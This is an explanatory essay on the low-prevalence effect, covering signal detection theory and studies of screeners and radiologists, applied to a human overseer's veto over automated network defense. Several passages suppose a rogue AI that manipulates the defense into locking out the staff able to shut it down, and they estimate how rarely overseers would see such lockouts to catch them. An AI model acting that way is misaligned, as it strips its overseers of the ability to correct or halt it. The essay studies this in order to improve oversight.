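# The Low-Prevalence Effect: Why People Miss Rare Threats, and What It Means for a Human Veto over Automated Defense

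## Hits, misses and the human veto

The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss a target more often when it rarely appears. Prevalence is the share of cases that contain a target, such as the share of suitcases that hold a weapon or of mammograms that show a cancer. Psychologists have measured the effect in laboratory search tasks, simulated baggage screening and medical images. Many of the targets people most want to find are rare. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, put prevalence well below 1% in cancer screening and airport baggage checks, while laboratory search tasks typically include a target in half of trials.

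People who supervise automated systems also have to spot rare events. A good system makes few mistakes, and the supervisor's job is to notice them.

Suppose an organization lets software defend its computer network. The software takes 10,000 actions a day, such as isolating servers that seem to be under an attacker's control and revoking credentials that seem stolen. Ten of the 10,000 are harmful, so the prevalence of harmful actions is 0.1%. A human overseer sees each action before it takes effect and can cancel it within a short period called the veto window. If the overseer does nothing, the action goes ahead.

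The numbers are invented, but software already takes actions of this kind. Microsoft documents a feature of its Defender products that cuts a device off from most of the network when the software detects, with high confidence, that an attacker is using it as a foothold. Another feature suspends compromised user accounts. Unlike in the example, human control comes after the action, when security staff can review what the software did and undo it. A veto comes before the action, so it can prevent immediate damage that can't be undone later, such as a hospital losing access to its patient records for an hour.

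A defensive action can do harm because the software made a mistake, such as isolating a healthy server that other systems needed, or because someone manipulated the software. CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026) mentions a warning from security researchers that an attacker could, under certain conditions, turn such a function against the defender's own user accounts. The main concern here is a rogue AI, an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it. A rogue AI might cause the defense to lock out the staff who could shut the AI down.

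Ten thousand actions a day, spread evenly around the clock, is one every 8.6 seconds. With a one-minute veto window, about seven actions would be open to veto at any moment. If three people split the day into equal shifts, each would see about 3,300 actions, three or four of them harmful.

### Silence counts as approval

A veto gives a person less control than a requirement to approve. Sharkey (2018), in *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems*, lists five levels of human control over weapons, from strongest to weakest. At the first level, a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack. At the third, a program selects the target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program selects the target and the person has a limited time to veto. At the fifth, the program attacks with no human involvement.

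Approval and veto can look alike on a screen, since in both cases a person looks at a proposed action and decides. They differ when the person does not decide. If an overseer is distracted, overloaded or still making up their mind, the action waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. The absence of a veto can therefore mean either that the overseer judged the action acceptable or that they never looked at it, and a log of vetoes does not show which.

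Organizations accept this weakness for the sake of speed. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, describes how people in automated security work are moving from *in* the loop, where they approve each action, to *on* the loop, where they monitor a stream of actions, to *out* of the loop, where they read a summary later. A veto belongs to someone on the loop. Some defensive actions cannot wait even for a possible veto. Ghanem argues that when a computer is already leaking data, requiring approval for each action would be only for show, and the organization would end up dropping the requirement. Ghanem would instead have an accountable person authorize a class of reversible actions in advance, let the automated system take them at its own speed, and audit them afterwards. The Cipher Brief's *The limits of human oversight at machine speed* argues more generally that human review can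 be both a safeguard and a handicap against a fast opponent.

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act nevertheless requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, as a way to reduce the risks that technical safeguards do not remove (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026, *Keeping an Eye on AI*). The European Data Protection Supervisor (2025) warns that merely including a person is unlikely to prevent wrongful or harmful outcomes. This raises the question of how often the person in the example would catch one of the ten.

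### Four outcomes

Each action is either harmful or correct, and the overseer either vetoes it or stays silent. Psychology has standard names for the four possible outcomes.

| | Overseer vetoes | Overseer stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is harmful** | Hit: the veto prevents the harm | Miss: the harm goes ahead |
| **Action is correct** | False alarm, or false veto: the veto blocks a useful defense | Correct rejection: the defense goes ahead |

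The last term, "correct rejection", is confusing here because the overseer lets the action go through and correctly rejects the suspicion that it is harmful.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment in which language models serve as the overseers, uses the same scheme. Rejecting an error is a hit, and rejecting a correct recommendation is a false alarm. Because a generally suspicious overseer will reject some errors by accident, the experimenters also record a "right-reason hit" when the overseer rejects an error and correctly names what was wrong.

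The hit rate, H, is the share of harmful actions that the overseer vetoes, and the miss rate is 1 − H. The false-alarm rate, F, is the share of correct actions that the overseer vetoes. Wixted (2026) points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that the table has four cells but only two independent rates, one per row, because the two rates in each row add up to one.

Neither rate means much alone. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) makes this point with a mathematical model of checking, in which rejecting everything would detect every error if false alarms were neither limited nor penalized. An overseer who vetoes all 10,000 actions has a perfect hit rate but prevents the defense from acting at all. Overall accuracy is an even worse measure. An overseer who never vetoes anything is right about 9,990 of the 10,000 actions, and so has 99.9% accuracy despite a hit rate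 of zero.

### Two curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory is the standard way to combine the two rates. It separately measures how well a person can tell targets from non-targets and how readily that person reports a target. Psychologists developed it to study the detection of faint lights and tones, and researchers now also apply it to medical diagnosis, jury verdicts and industrial inspection. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate and unfair AI outputs. Gaube and colleagues also treat monitoring an AI system as signal detection, in which overseers gather cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in.

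In the running example, the overseer forms an impression of how suspicious each action is. This impression is noisy because a harmful action may come with an innocent-looking explanation, a correct one may touch a sensitive server, and the overseer's attention wanders. In the simplest version of the theory, plotting how often each degree of suspicion occurs among correct actions gives a bell curve. Harmful actions give a second bell curve of the same width, further to the right because they look more suspicious on average. The curves overlap, and no overseer can be sure whether an action in the overlap is correct or harmful.

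The overseer has to choose a cut-off on this scale and veto every action above it. The hit rate is the share of the area under the harmful curve that lies to the right of the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate is the same measure for the correct curve. Each curve shows proportions within its own group, so the picture doesn't show that correct actions outnumber harmful ones 999 to 1 in the example.

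A veto depends on two separate quantities. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime," is the distance between the centers of the two curves. The criterion, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into the point on a bell curve that has that proportion of the area under the curve to its left. The point is measured in standard deviations (the usual unit of spread) from the center. Half of the area lies to the left of the center, so z(0.5) is 0. The value is negative for smaller proportions and positive for larger ones.

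The formulas can be derived by placing the center of the correct curve at 0, the center of the harmful curve at d′ and the cut-off at *k*. F is the share of correct actions above the cut-off, so z(F) = −*k*. H is the share of harmful actions above it, so z(H) = d′ − *k*. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) cancels *k* and leaves d′. Averaging the two and reversing the sign gives *k* − d′/2, the distance from the midpoint between the centers to the cut-off.

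Suppose an overseer vetoes 80% of harmful actions and 10% of correct ones. A table or spreadsheet gives z(0.80) as about 0.84 and z(0.10) as about −1.28. Sensitivity is then 0.84 + 1.28, or about 2.12, and the criterion is −½(0.84 − 1.28), or about 0.22. A positive criterion puts the cut-off above the midpoint, so this overseer leans slightly toward not vetoing. (Some authors leave out the minus sign, which reverses what a positive value means.) Over a day, the overseer stops eight of the ten harmful actions but also 999 correct ones, so only eight of the 1,007 vetoes are warranted.

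Other overseers could have the same sensitivity but behave quite differently. *Beyond Accuracy* illustrates its measures with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 58%. Those rates also give a d′ of about 2.12, so the near-perfect hit rate comes entirely from a lower cut-off.

| Overseer (all with d′ ≈ 2.12) | c | H | F | Harmful actions stopped, of 10 | Correct actions stopped, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
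| Suspicious | −1.26 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 9.9 | 5,794 |
| Worked case | 0.22 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 8.0 | 999 |
| Trusting | 1.26 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 4.2 | 100 |

The best row depends on how common harmful actions are and how bad each kind of error is. Moving from row to row only exchanges misses for false vetoes. To reduce both, the overseer needs curves that overlap less, which takes better evidence about each action or more skill in reading it. In the model in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, human capability, the number of inspection steps and automated checks all add to the precision of the evidence, and sensitivity (d′) grows with the square root of that precision. Doubling d′ therefore takes four times the precision.

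The distinction between sensitivity and cut-off has practical consequences. Stanislaw and Todorov recall that radiologists in the 1940s were disturbed to find that they classified the same X-rays differently. They disagreed partly because they used different cut-offs, so the profession could instruct them to go through all the images with a low cut-off, then re-examine the positive ones with a high one. That instruction would have done little if the only problem had been poor sensitivity.

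Any d′ in this setting needs caution for two reasons. First, the formula assumes that both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide. Stanislaw and Todorov call the equal-width assumption particularly suspect, and testing it requires graded confidence ratings rather than yes-or-no answers. If the assumption fails, d′ can change merely because the cut-off moved. Second, rare targets yield little data. With ten harmful actions a day, catching seven instead of eight would lower the estimated d′ from 2.12 to 1.81, and catching nine would raise it to 2.56. Catching all ten would give no usable value, because z(1) is infinite. Stanislaw and Todorov report that the most common remedy is to subtract half a case from a perfect score, so that ten out of ten becomes 9.5 out of ten.

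### The argument against relying on the veto

The low-prevalence effect suggests a simple argument that an overseer's veto offers poor protection:

1. Harmful actions are rare among the actions that an automated defense takes.
2. People miss rare targets more often than common ones.
3. Vetoing automated actions resembles the tasks in which researchers have shown this.
4. No practical remedy restores detection.

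Therefore the veto is unreliable: the overseer will too often let the rare harmful action through.

Calling a human veto "unreliable" requires a standard, because a person could catch every error by vetoing every action. A reliable veto must have both a high hit rate and a rate of false vetoes that the organization can accept.

Damage from an automated defense almost has to be rare, since nobody would keep a system that did damage every third time it acted. The claim that people miss rare targets more often comes from experiments. Caruso and colleagues cite studies in which miss rates rose from 10% to as much as 30–40% when only prevalence changed. But this claim compares rare targets with common ones, while the reliability of a human veto depends on the absolute miss rate. Someone who hardly ever misses a common target could miss rare ones several times as often and still be dependable,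 so the conclusion depends largely on the size of the effect and on how often the overseer misses common targets.

Applying findings from search experiments to the human veto assumes that the two tasks are similar. In a typical experiment, a subject scans a picture for an object and answers yes or no. The overseer reads about a proposed action, judges what it would do, and answers "no" by letting the time run out. Both must find a rare target among many harmless cases, using imperfect evidence. Only experiments can settle whether the differences between the tasks raise or lower the miss rate.

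The claim about remedies is the most vulnerable of the four, because one practical remedy would refute it. But to count as practical, a remedy would have to work when a new action arrives every nine seconds, which is a demanding standard.

If the argument succeeds, it counts only against a person's power to catch individual bad actions. Ghanem reserves for people the authority to decide what a system is supposed to do, the duty to answer for it, and the power to halt it altogether. None of these requires anyone to judge 10,000 actions a day.

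## How much more often people miss rare targets

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked untrained volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures of overlapping objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. They could look at each picture for as long as they liked, so lack of time cannot explain the difference.

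Much of the later work on the low-prevalence effect starts from this experiment. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, explains why the researchers had volunteers look for tools instead of having radiologists look for tumors. An experiment on rare targets needs thousands of cases, because 2,000 pictures at 1% prevalence contain only 20 targets. A radiologist might read thousands of cases in a year but could not read that many in an afternoon. The researchers imitated the ambiguity and overlap of X-ray images in their pictures, hoping the results would carry over to radiology.

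In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) had volunteers search X-ray images of bags for weapons. The volunteers missed 20% of the weapons at 50% prevalence and 46% at 2%. Other laboratories have found similar miss rates. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets at a prevalence of 10% or below. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites similar results from people looking for a letter T among Ls, so the effect doesn't depend on realistic pictures.

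### The same shift hurts some searchers more than others

Rarity multiplied misses by about four in the 2005 experiment with tools and by a little over two in the 2007 one with weapons. These ratios depend heavily on how many targets people miss to begin with, so signal detection theory allows a fairer comparison. Its formulas for sensitivity and criterion imply that z(H) = d′/2 − c, so if sensitivity stays the same, any fall in z(H) is an equal rise in the criterion. In 2005 the hit rate fell from 93% to 70%, which lowers z(H) from 1.476 to 0.524 and raises the criterion by about 0.95. In 2007 the hit rate fell from 80% to 54%, which raises the criterion by about 0.74. The two results are fairly close on this scale, although the ratios make the effect look much stronger for tools than for weapons.

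The same calculation shows what shifts of this size would do to searchers who start from different miss rates.

| Missed when targets are common | Missed when rare, if c rises by 0.74 | Missed when rare, if c rises by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 8% |
| 5% | 18% | 24% |
| 20% | 46% | 54% |

The bottom row fits the overseer in the earlier worked case, who vetoes 80% of harmful actions. If the organization had measured that 80% in a drill where half of the actions were harmful, the overseer might veto closer to 50% on the job. The top row is the best case for the veto. Even if the miss rate rose six- or eightfold, the overseer would still catch more than 90% of the rare harmful actions.

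These numbers are rough because they are based on the assumption that a higher cut-off causes every extra miss, but people also give up searching sooner when targets are rare.

### Airport screeners and radiologists

Professionals might do better than volunteers, who have little practice and little at stake. In 2013 Wolfe and three colleagues published a test of newly trained US airport screeners. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that the screeners searched five sets of bags, and that banned objects were scarce in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at finding the objects in the fourth set, so their training had not made them immune to the effect. The study is weaker evidence than the volunteer experiments in one respect, because practice may account for part of the improvement. The fourth set came late, and the improvement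 lasted into the fifth.

Some reported miss rates at real checkpoints are much higher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites one as high as 95% for baggage screeners. That figure provides little evidence about the effect of prevalence, because there is no matching figure for the same screeners looking for the same objects when they were common.

The best evidence from working professionals comes from mammography. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, measured how many cancers radiologists missed during their ordinary work. Fourteen breast-imaging specialists at a large academic hospital agreed to take part. Over nine months, the researchers added 100 old mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal flow of screening cases under fictitious names. These were planted cases, meaning known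 cases added to a reviewer's work as a test. They arrived so slowly that the prevalence of cancer rose only from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case was out of place.

Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen readers read all 100 mammograms in a session of about three hours. Half of the cases now contained a cancer, and the readers knew they were in a study.

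The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic but only 12% of the same cancers in the session. Their false alarm rate was lower in the clinic, at 20% compared with 27% in the session, although that difference could be chance. In the clinic they missed 15 cancers. At least one of the six readers found each of these in the later session, and all six readers found seven of them.

The calculated sensitivity (d′) was 1.79 in the session and 1.37 in the clinic, and the criterion (c) was −0.28 in the session and 0.16 in the clinic. The radiologists therefore leaned slightly toward reporting a cancer in the session and slightly away from it in the clinic. The drop in sensitivity could be due to chance, because there were only 50 cancers and 50 normal mammograms.

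The two conditions differed in more than prevalence, since one was a clinic with real patients and the other a laboratory exercise. Evans and colleagues concede this but say the ideal experiment is impossible, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer, and nobody can ask them to read thousands of normal mammograms in a laboratory. They argue that the clinic should have made radiologists more careful, because the patients seemed real. *The "laboratory" effect* (Gur, Bandos and colleagues, 2008) gives some independent support for this. It compared radiologists' readings of the same mammograms in both settings and found significantly better performance in the clinic. The result concerns overall performance, not misses alone, but it makes the clinic setting a less likely explanation for the extra misses.

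The researchers had also picked fairly subtle cancers. Even so, Wolfe notes that a 30% miss rate is within the 20–30% that other studies estimate for breast screening. He suggests that low prevalence might cause perhaps half of all screening misses, though this is a guess from one study of one hospital. Cytologists, who examine cells for signs of cancer, show a similar effect when they read cervical screening tests. Outside medicine, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites experiments in which drivers became less likely to notice road hazards as these became rarer.

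### Contrary results from radiology

Some radiologists had good reason to doubt the effect. In *Prevalence effect in a laboratory environment*, Gur, Rockette and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of abnormalities in a reading study and found no significant effect on diagnostic performance.

Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut-off. The area is 0.5 for someone who guesses and 1 for someone who separates the two kinds of case perfectly. Moving the cut-off only moves a reader to another point on the same curve, so the area stays the same. The three overseers in the earlier table miss 1%, 20% and 58% of harmful actions, yet with equal bell curves all three have an area of about 0.93. An unchanged area is therefore good evidence that prevalence did not affect sensitivity,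 but almost no evidence about the miss rate. Evans and colleagues add that Gur's group reanalyzed the 2003 data and found that the readers' confidence ratings had changed with prevalence in a way that fits a criterion shift.

Two other experiments changed only what radiologists believed about prevalence. In *The effect of abnormality-prevalence expectation on expert observer performance and visual search*, 22 experienced radiologists each read the same 30 chest images twice. Fifteen images were abnormal, but the researchers told different groups that 9, 15 or 22 were, or gave no number. This had no significant effect on ROC performance, but the result is open to the same objection.

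Fanshawe, Phillips and colleagues (2016), in *Do prevalence expectations affect patterns of visual search and decision-making*, measured how often thirteen trainee radiologists found polyps, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The trainees watched ten 30-second videos of the inside of a colon and clicked when they saw a polyp. Five videos contained one. Each trainee saw the same ten videos three times, believing that they came from populations with a prevalence of 20%, 50% and 80%. The trainees found 71% of the polyps when they expected 20%, 86% when they expected 50%, and 75% when they expected 80%. The rise from 71% to 86% is statistically significant and in the expected direction. But if expectation were driving detection, the trainees should have found the most polyps when they expected 80%. Two difficult videos probably account for most of the variation.

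Neither experiment made targets rare. Half the cases contained an abnormality, whatever the researchers had told the readers, and the lowest prevalence figures they announced were 20% and 30%. The studies are a reason not to assume that professionals will miss more whenever they are told prevalence is low, but they are weak evidence against the 30% miss rate in the clinic. The wider literature is still mixed, as Fanshawe and colleagues point out. Studies of mammograms, ankle X-rays and images of the lung's arteries have found more misses or lower confidence at low prevalence, while the evidence from chest X-rays is weaker.

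### Items that almost never appear

In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs (2014) studied targets rarer than 1% using data from Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players inspect simulated X-rays of carry-on bags. The game supplied more searches than any laboratory could run. Medical Xpress' *Screeners miss the really rare stuff* (2013) reports that players searched 20 million virtual suitcases between December 2012 and March 2013.

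Players had to look for 78 kinds of illegal item. When a kind appeared in more than 1% of searches, players missed it 8% of the time. Thirty kinds each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of searches, and players missed those 73% of the time.

Unlike in the other experiments, only particular illegal items were rare here. Half of the bags contained some illegal item, so players did not see long runs of harmless luggage and had no reason to get used to answering "no". Mitroff attributes the misses to players giving low priority to items they seldom saw.

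In medical screening, too, any given sign of breast cancer can be ten times rarer than breast cancer itself, as Mitroff points out in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Harmful automated actions would also be of different kinds, and in the running example most might be ordinary mistakes. If one harmful action in a hundred locks out the staff who could shut down a rogue AI, these lockouts make up 0.001% of all actions, and the three overseers together would see one every ten days. An overseer who is good at catching ordinary mistakes could still be poor at catching these lockouts.

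Mitroff and Biggs analyzed data from games that had already been played, so they did not control which items were rare. If the rarest items were also the hardest to recognize, some of the gap between 92% and 27% is due to that difficulty rather than to frequency. But a curve based on the logarithm of an item's frequency accounted for about 92% of the variation in detection among items, which would be unlikely if frequency didn't matter.

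### The pooled experiments

A July 2026 meta-analysis by Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared visual search at a low target prevalence (1–30%) with search at a medium one (40–60%). The meta-analysis includes the 2007 baggage experiments but not the 2005 experiment, the screener study, the mammography study or the Airport Scanner data, so those four are additional evidence.

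The experiments used different tasks, so the meta-analysis needs a common scale. It uses Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (mean at medium prevalence − mean at low prevalence) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of people's scores, and *J* is a number slightly below 1 that corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. A *g* of 1 means the two averages are about one standard deviation apart. Psychologists conventionally call 0.8 a large effect.

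For the criterion, *g* was −1.80 (95% confidence interval −2.14 to −1.46). The minus sign means the criterion was higher at low prevalence. If criteria follow a bell curve, the average person searching for rare targets demands more evidence before reporting one than about 96% of people searching for common targets. For sensitivity, *g* was 0.13 (95% confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). This interval includes zero, so the experiments show no reliable change in sensitivity.

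Converting a *g* of −1.80 into a miss rate requires knowing how much people's criteria vary. If their standard deviation were 0.4, *c* would rise by 0.72, close to the shift in the 2007 experiment, but if it were 0.2, the rise would be only 0.36.

The effect also varies a lot around this average. Caruso and colleagues calculated a prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new study should fall 95% of the time. For the criterion, it runs from −3.50 to −0.10. Someone testing the effect in a new task, such as vetoing automated actions, can be fairly confident about its direction if the task resembles the old ones, but its size could be anything from barely noticeable to very large.

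The shift did not differ reliably between novices and professionals, or between medical images and simulated baggage, everyday objects or letters. There was too little usable data to judge searches for simple shapes. Time limits made no reliable difference either, whether people had 8–12 seconds per image, less than 6 seconds, or no limit. The overseer's pace of one action every 8.6 seconds falls within the 8–12 second range. These results do not rule out real differences. An earlier meta-analysis by Horowitz (2017) found a smaller shift for baggage and a larger one for shapes, but it drew on only 13 publications and did not describe any adjustment for several results coming from the same study.

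The shift was larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they had been right, and when the gap in prevalence was wider. Each extra percentage point between the medium and low conditions was associated with an increase of 0.054 in *g*. Comparing 50% with 20% should therefore produce a shift about one unit of *g* smaller than comparing 50% with 2%, which may be another reason why the studies of radiologists' expectations found so little.

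The true average is probably smaller than 1.80. The largest and most precise studies reported the smallest shifts. That pattern appears when researchers or journals leave weak results unpublished, and the meta-analysis included only published work. Caruso and colleagues think differences between tasks are the likelier cause. They also had to leave out more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons because the original papers did not report enough data. However, they sometimes had to use a cautious formula that underestimates effects. These problems probably don't account for the whole shift, but they make 1.80 a poor number to use in a calculation about a particular overseer.

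### Below one case in a hundred

Most of the low-prevalence conditions in the meta-analysis lie between 2% and 5%, and very few experiments of any kind go below 1%. Real threats are usually much rarer. Breast screening in North America finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to Wolfe. Caruso and colleagues cite a US government figure of 5,028 firearms stopped at airport checkpoints in the first nine months of 2024, or about 18 a day across the country.

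The gap in the research is understandable, because showing each participant 20 targets at the overseer's prevalence of 0.1% takes 20,000 cases. At ten seconds per case, each person would have to search for more than 55 hours.

Existing results give conflicting hints about detection when prevalence falls below 1%. Caruso and colleagues found a roughly linear relationship between prevalence and the criterion shift. If that holds, going from 1% to 0.1% adds only about 0.05 to *g*, because the drop is less than one percentage point, and the overseer should do hardly worse than volunteers at 1%. Mitroff and Biggs found a logarithmic relationship, in which every tenfold drop in frequency reduces detection by the same amount. In that case, going from 1% to 0.1% reduces detection as much as going from 10% to 1%.

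Neither the straight line nor the logarithmic curve settles how often people miss very rare targets. The line comes almost entirely from conditions above 1% prevalence, where so many studies cluster at 2–5% that it would be hard to tell a line from a curve. The logarithmic curve covers very rare items, but it describes the rarity of one kind of item among many, and it can't hold at every level of rarity because detection can't fall below zero. For harmful actions as a whole, a reasonable starting guess is a miss rate like the 30–46% that volunteers showed at 1–2% prevalence, if the actions are about as hard to recognize as those targets. For a kind of harm that the overseer has almost never seen, the closest measurement available is the 73% miss rate from the game.

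## Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have proposed three causes of the low-prevalence effect. When targets are rare, searchers may give up sooner, so a baggage screener stops looking before reaching a knife. They may demand more evidence before they accept an item as a target, so the screener looks straight at the knife and takes it for something harmless. Or they may answer "no target" out of habit and immediately want to take it back, as when the screener recognizes the knife just after pressing the "clear" button. All three errors count as misses, so a miss rate alone does not show which one occurred.

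The distinction matters for a veto because an overseer who recognizes a harmful action a second too late needs a way to change the decision, but one who never read the action's details would have no reason to use it.

### A model with two thresholds

In 2010 Wolfe and Van Wert published a model that covers both giving up too soon and rejecting a target after looking at it. Caruso and colleagues describe it as a leading account of the effect. In the model, a search is a loop:

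1. The searcher picks out one item in the picture.
2. The searcher weighs the evidence that this item is a target. If the evidence reaches the identification threshold, the searcher answers "target" and the search is over.
3. If it doesn't, the searcher rejects the item. Meanwhile, a signal to quit has been building up since the search began. If that signal has reached the quitting threshold, the searcher answers "no target".
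4. Otherwise the searcher picks out another item and the loop starts again.

When targets are rare, the identification threshold rises, so a target has to look more convincing. The quitting threshold falls, so the search ends after fewer items. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had already suggested in 2005 that a long run of correct "no target" answers leads people to end their searches more and more quickly.

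The hit rate in this model is a product:

H = *s* × *r*

Here *s* is the chance that the searcher inspects the target before quitting, and *r* is the chance of recognizing it once inspected. False alarms also depend on both thresholds. If the searcher mistakes an ordinary item for a target with probability *f*, and inspects *n* items before quitting, the false-alarm rate is

F = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

In this invented example, a searcher inspects a picture of 20 items in random order, normally checking 18 of them. When inspecting a target, the searcher recognizes it 95% of the time, and mistakes one ordinary item in a thousand for a target. The table shows two ways the searcher could lose the same number of hits. The last row assumes that targets and ordinary items have bell curves of the same shape, as in the earlier account of signal detection.

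| | Items inspected | Target recognized if inspected | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal search | 18 | 95% | 86% | 1.8% |
| Lower quitting threshold | 12 | 95% | 57% | 1.2% |
| Higher identification threshold | 18 | 63% | 57% | 0.01% |

Quitting sooner removes only a third of the false alarms, while the stricter identification threshold removes nearly all of them. The size of the drop in false alarms is therefore a clue to which threshold has changed.

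The two changes also have opposite effects on sensitivity (d′) if one calculates it from the final answers alone. In this example, d′ starts at about 3.2, falls to 2.4 when the searcher quits sooner, and rises to 3.9 when the searcher becomes stricter. Together they could leave d′ roughly unchanged, which would fit the pooled experiments, where rarity had no reliable effect on sensitivity.

### Giving up sooner

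People answer "no target" faster when targets are rare. Godwin, Menneer and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation to the emergence*, had sixteen people look for a T among L-like shapes. The searches alternated between two kinds, one with a T 95% of the time and the other with a T 5% of the time, so people could learn when to expect a target. People correctly answered "no target" about 20% sooner in the 5% searches when the rare and common Ts had different colors, but only about 5% sooner when they had the same color.

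People who answer faster may have looked at fewer items or inspected the same items more quickly. *Quitting thresholds in visual search are impacted by target present detection times* describes a more direct test that used eye tracking. The experimenters secretly added a target to the picture partway through a search, which let them control how long people took to find one. When targets appeared after two seconds instead of four, people looked at fewer items before giving up on pictures that had no target. Their "no target" answers came more than three seconds, or 25%, sooner than in a control experiment where no targets were added mid-search.

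The quitting threshold therefore shifts with experience. But the experimenters changed how quickly people found targets, not how often targets appeared, so the result supports the mechanism without showing how much of the low-prevalence effect it explains.

### Looking at a target and rejecting it

Eye tracking can roughly separate the two factors in the product. A miss is a failure of *s* if the searcher's eyes never landed on the target, and a failure of *r* if they did.

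Peltier and Becker (2016) had people search at high, medium and low prevalence and sorted their misses into two types. A miss was a selection error if the person never inspected the target and an identification error if the person inspected it but didn't recognize it. At the time, there was strong evidence that rarity lowers the quitting threshold but little that it makes people stricter about calling an item a target. Identification errors became more common as prevalence fell, which is evidence that people do become stricter.

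As targets became rarer, people also looked longer at targets and more briefly at everything else. Simple signal detection theory can't explain this, because it describes a cut-off on a scale of suspicion, not how long a decision takes. Peltier and Becker prefer a drift diffusion model, in which evidence about an item accumulates until it reaches one of two boundaries, "target" or "not a target". If the searcher starts closer to "not a target", the evidence reaches that boundary quickly for ordinary items. For a real target, the evidence has further to go, and random noise sometimes carries it to the wrong boundary first. Peltier and Becker found the same pattern when they showed the items in a rapid stream instead of a picture.

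Hout and three colleagues also combined eye tracking with rapid streams in *Failures of perception in the low-prevalence effect* (2015). *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) summarizes this and related work, though it attributes much of the effect to wandering attention. According to that summary, people often miss rare targets because they never look directly at them, and when they do look, they are more likely to reject a rare target than a common one, so both *s* and *r* fall.

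Researchers disagree about which matters more. In the alternating searches, Godwin and colleagues found no sign that rarity affected how long people took to first look at the T, but it did make them less likely to report the T after looking at it. Their estimates imply that the odds of reporting a T, once seen, were about eight times lower in the 5% searches when the rare T had its own color, and 2.7 times lower when it shared the color of the common one. People who had just seen many Ts of the same color were better at recognizing the rare one, but they still missed it more often in the searches where they didn't expect it. By contrast, *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* attributes most errors to incomplete search, citing earlier eye tracking by Peltier and Becker, and notes that in more than a third of their misses, radiologists never look at the area around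 the cancer.

These findings are compatible. The most common kind of miss doesn't have to be the kind that rarity increases most, and the balance between the kinds should depend on the picture. When there was a T to find, people in Godwin's experiment typically made just three fixations (pauses of the eye on one spot), so they had little opportunity to quit before reaching it. People searching a crowded X-ray have far more opportunity to quit too early.

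Identification errors can also have causes other than a strict threshold. Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues (2024), in *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic*, distinguish recognition errors from decision errors. In a recognition error, the eyes rest on or near the target for only a fraction of a second. The searcher may have moved on before finishing with the item, which is quitting early on a small scale. In a decision error, the searcher examines the target for longer and still classifies it wrongly. The longer looks that Peltier and Becker recorded are harder to explain as early quitting, so they are better evidence for a stricter threshold.

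### Answers that people would take back

Fleck and Mitroff offered a more reassuring explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They thought people often notice the rare target but have already pressed the key for "absent" out of habit. If so, searchers should be able to correct the error straight away.

The experimenters asked twenty young adults to look for tools among toys, clothing, birds, fruits and vegetables. Each picture contained 3 to 18 gray, partly blurred objects that did not overlap, and stayed on the screen until the person answered. Everyone did 200 searches at 50% prevalence, 200 at 10% and 1,000 at 2%, which took about 80 minutes. The experimenters announced each change in prevalence, warned people against answering "absent" automatically, and never told them whether an answer was right. Half of the participants could also press a key during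 the next search to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses without the option to correct | Misses with the option, before corrections | Misses with the option, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Without the extra key, people showed the usual low-prevalence effect. With it, they missed only 10% of targets at 2% prevalence, and the differences between the three prevalence levels were no longer statistically significant. Misses accounted for 94.4% of the corrections people made with the key.

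Response times support the same conclusion. In the group that could not correct their answers, people answered 231 milliseconds faster just before a miss than just before a hit. After a miss they slowed down by 161 milliseconds, although nobody had told them they had made a mistake, so they seem to have known about at least some of their misses.

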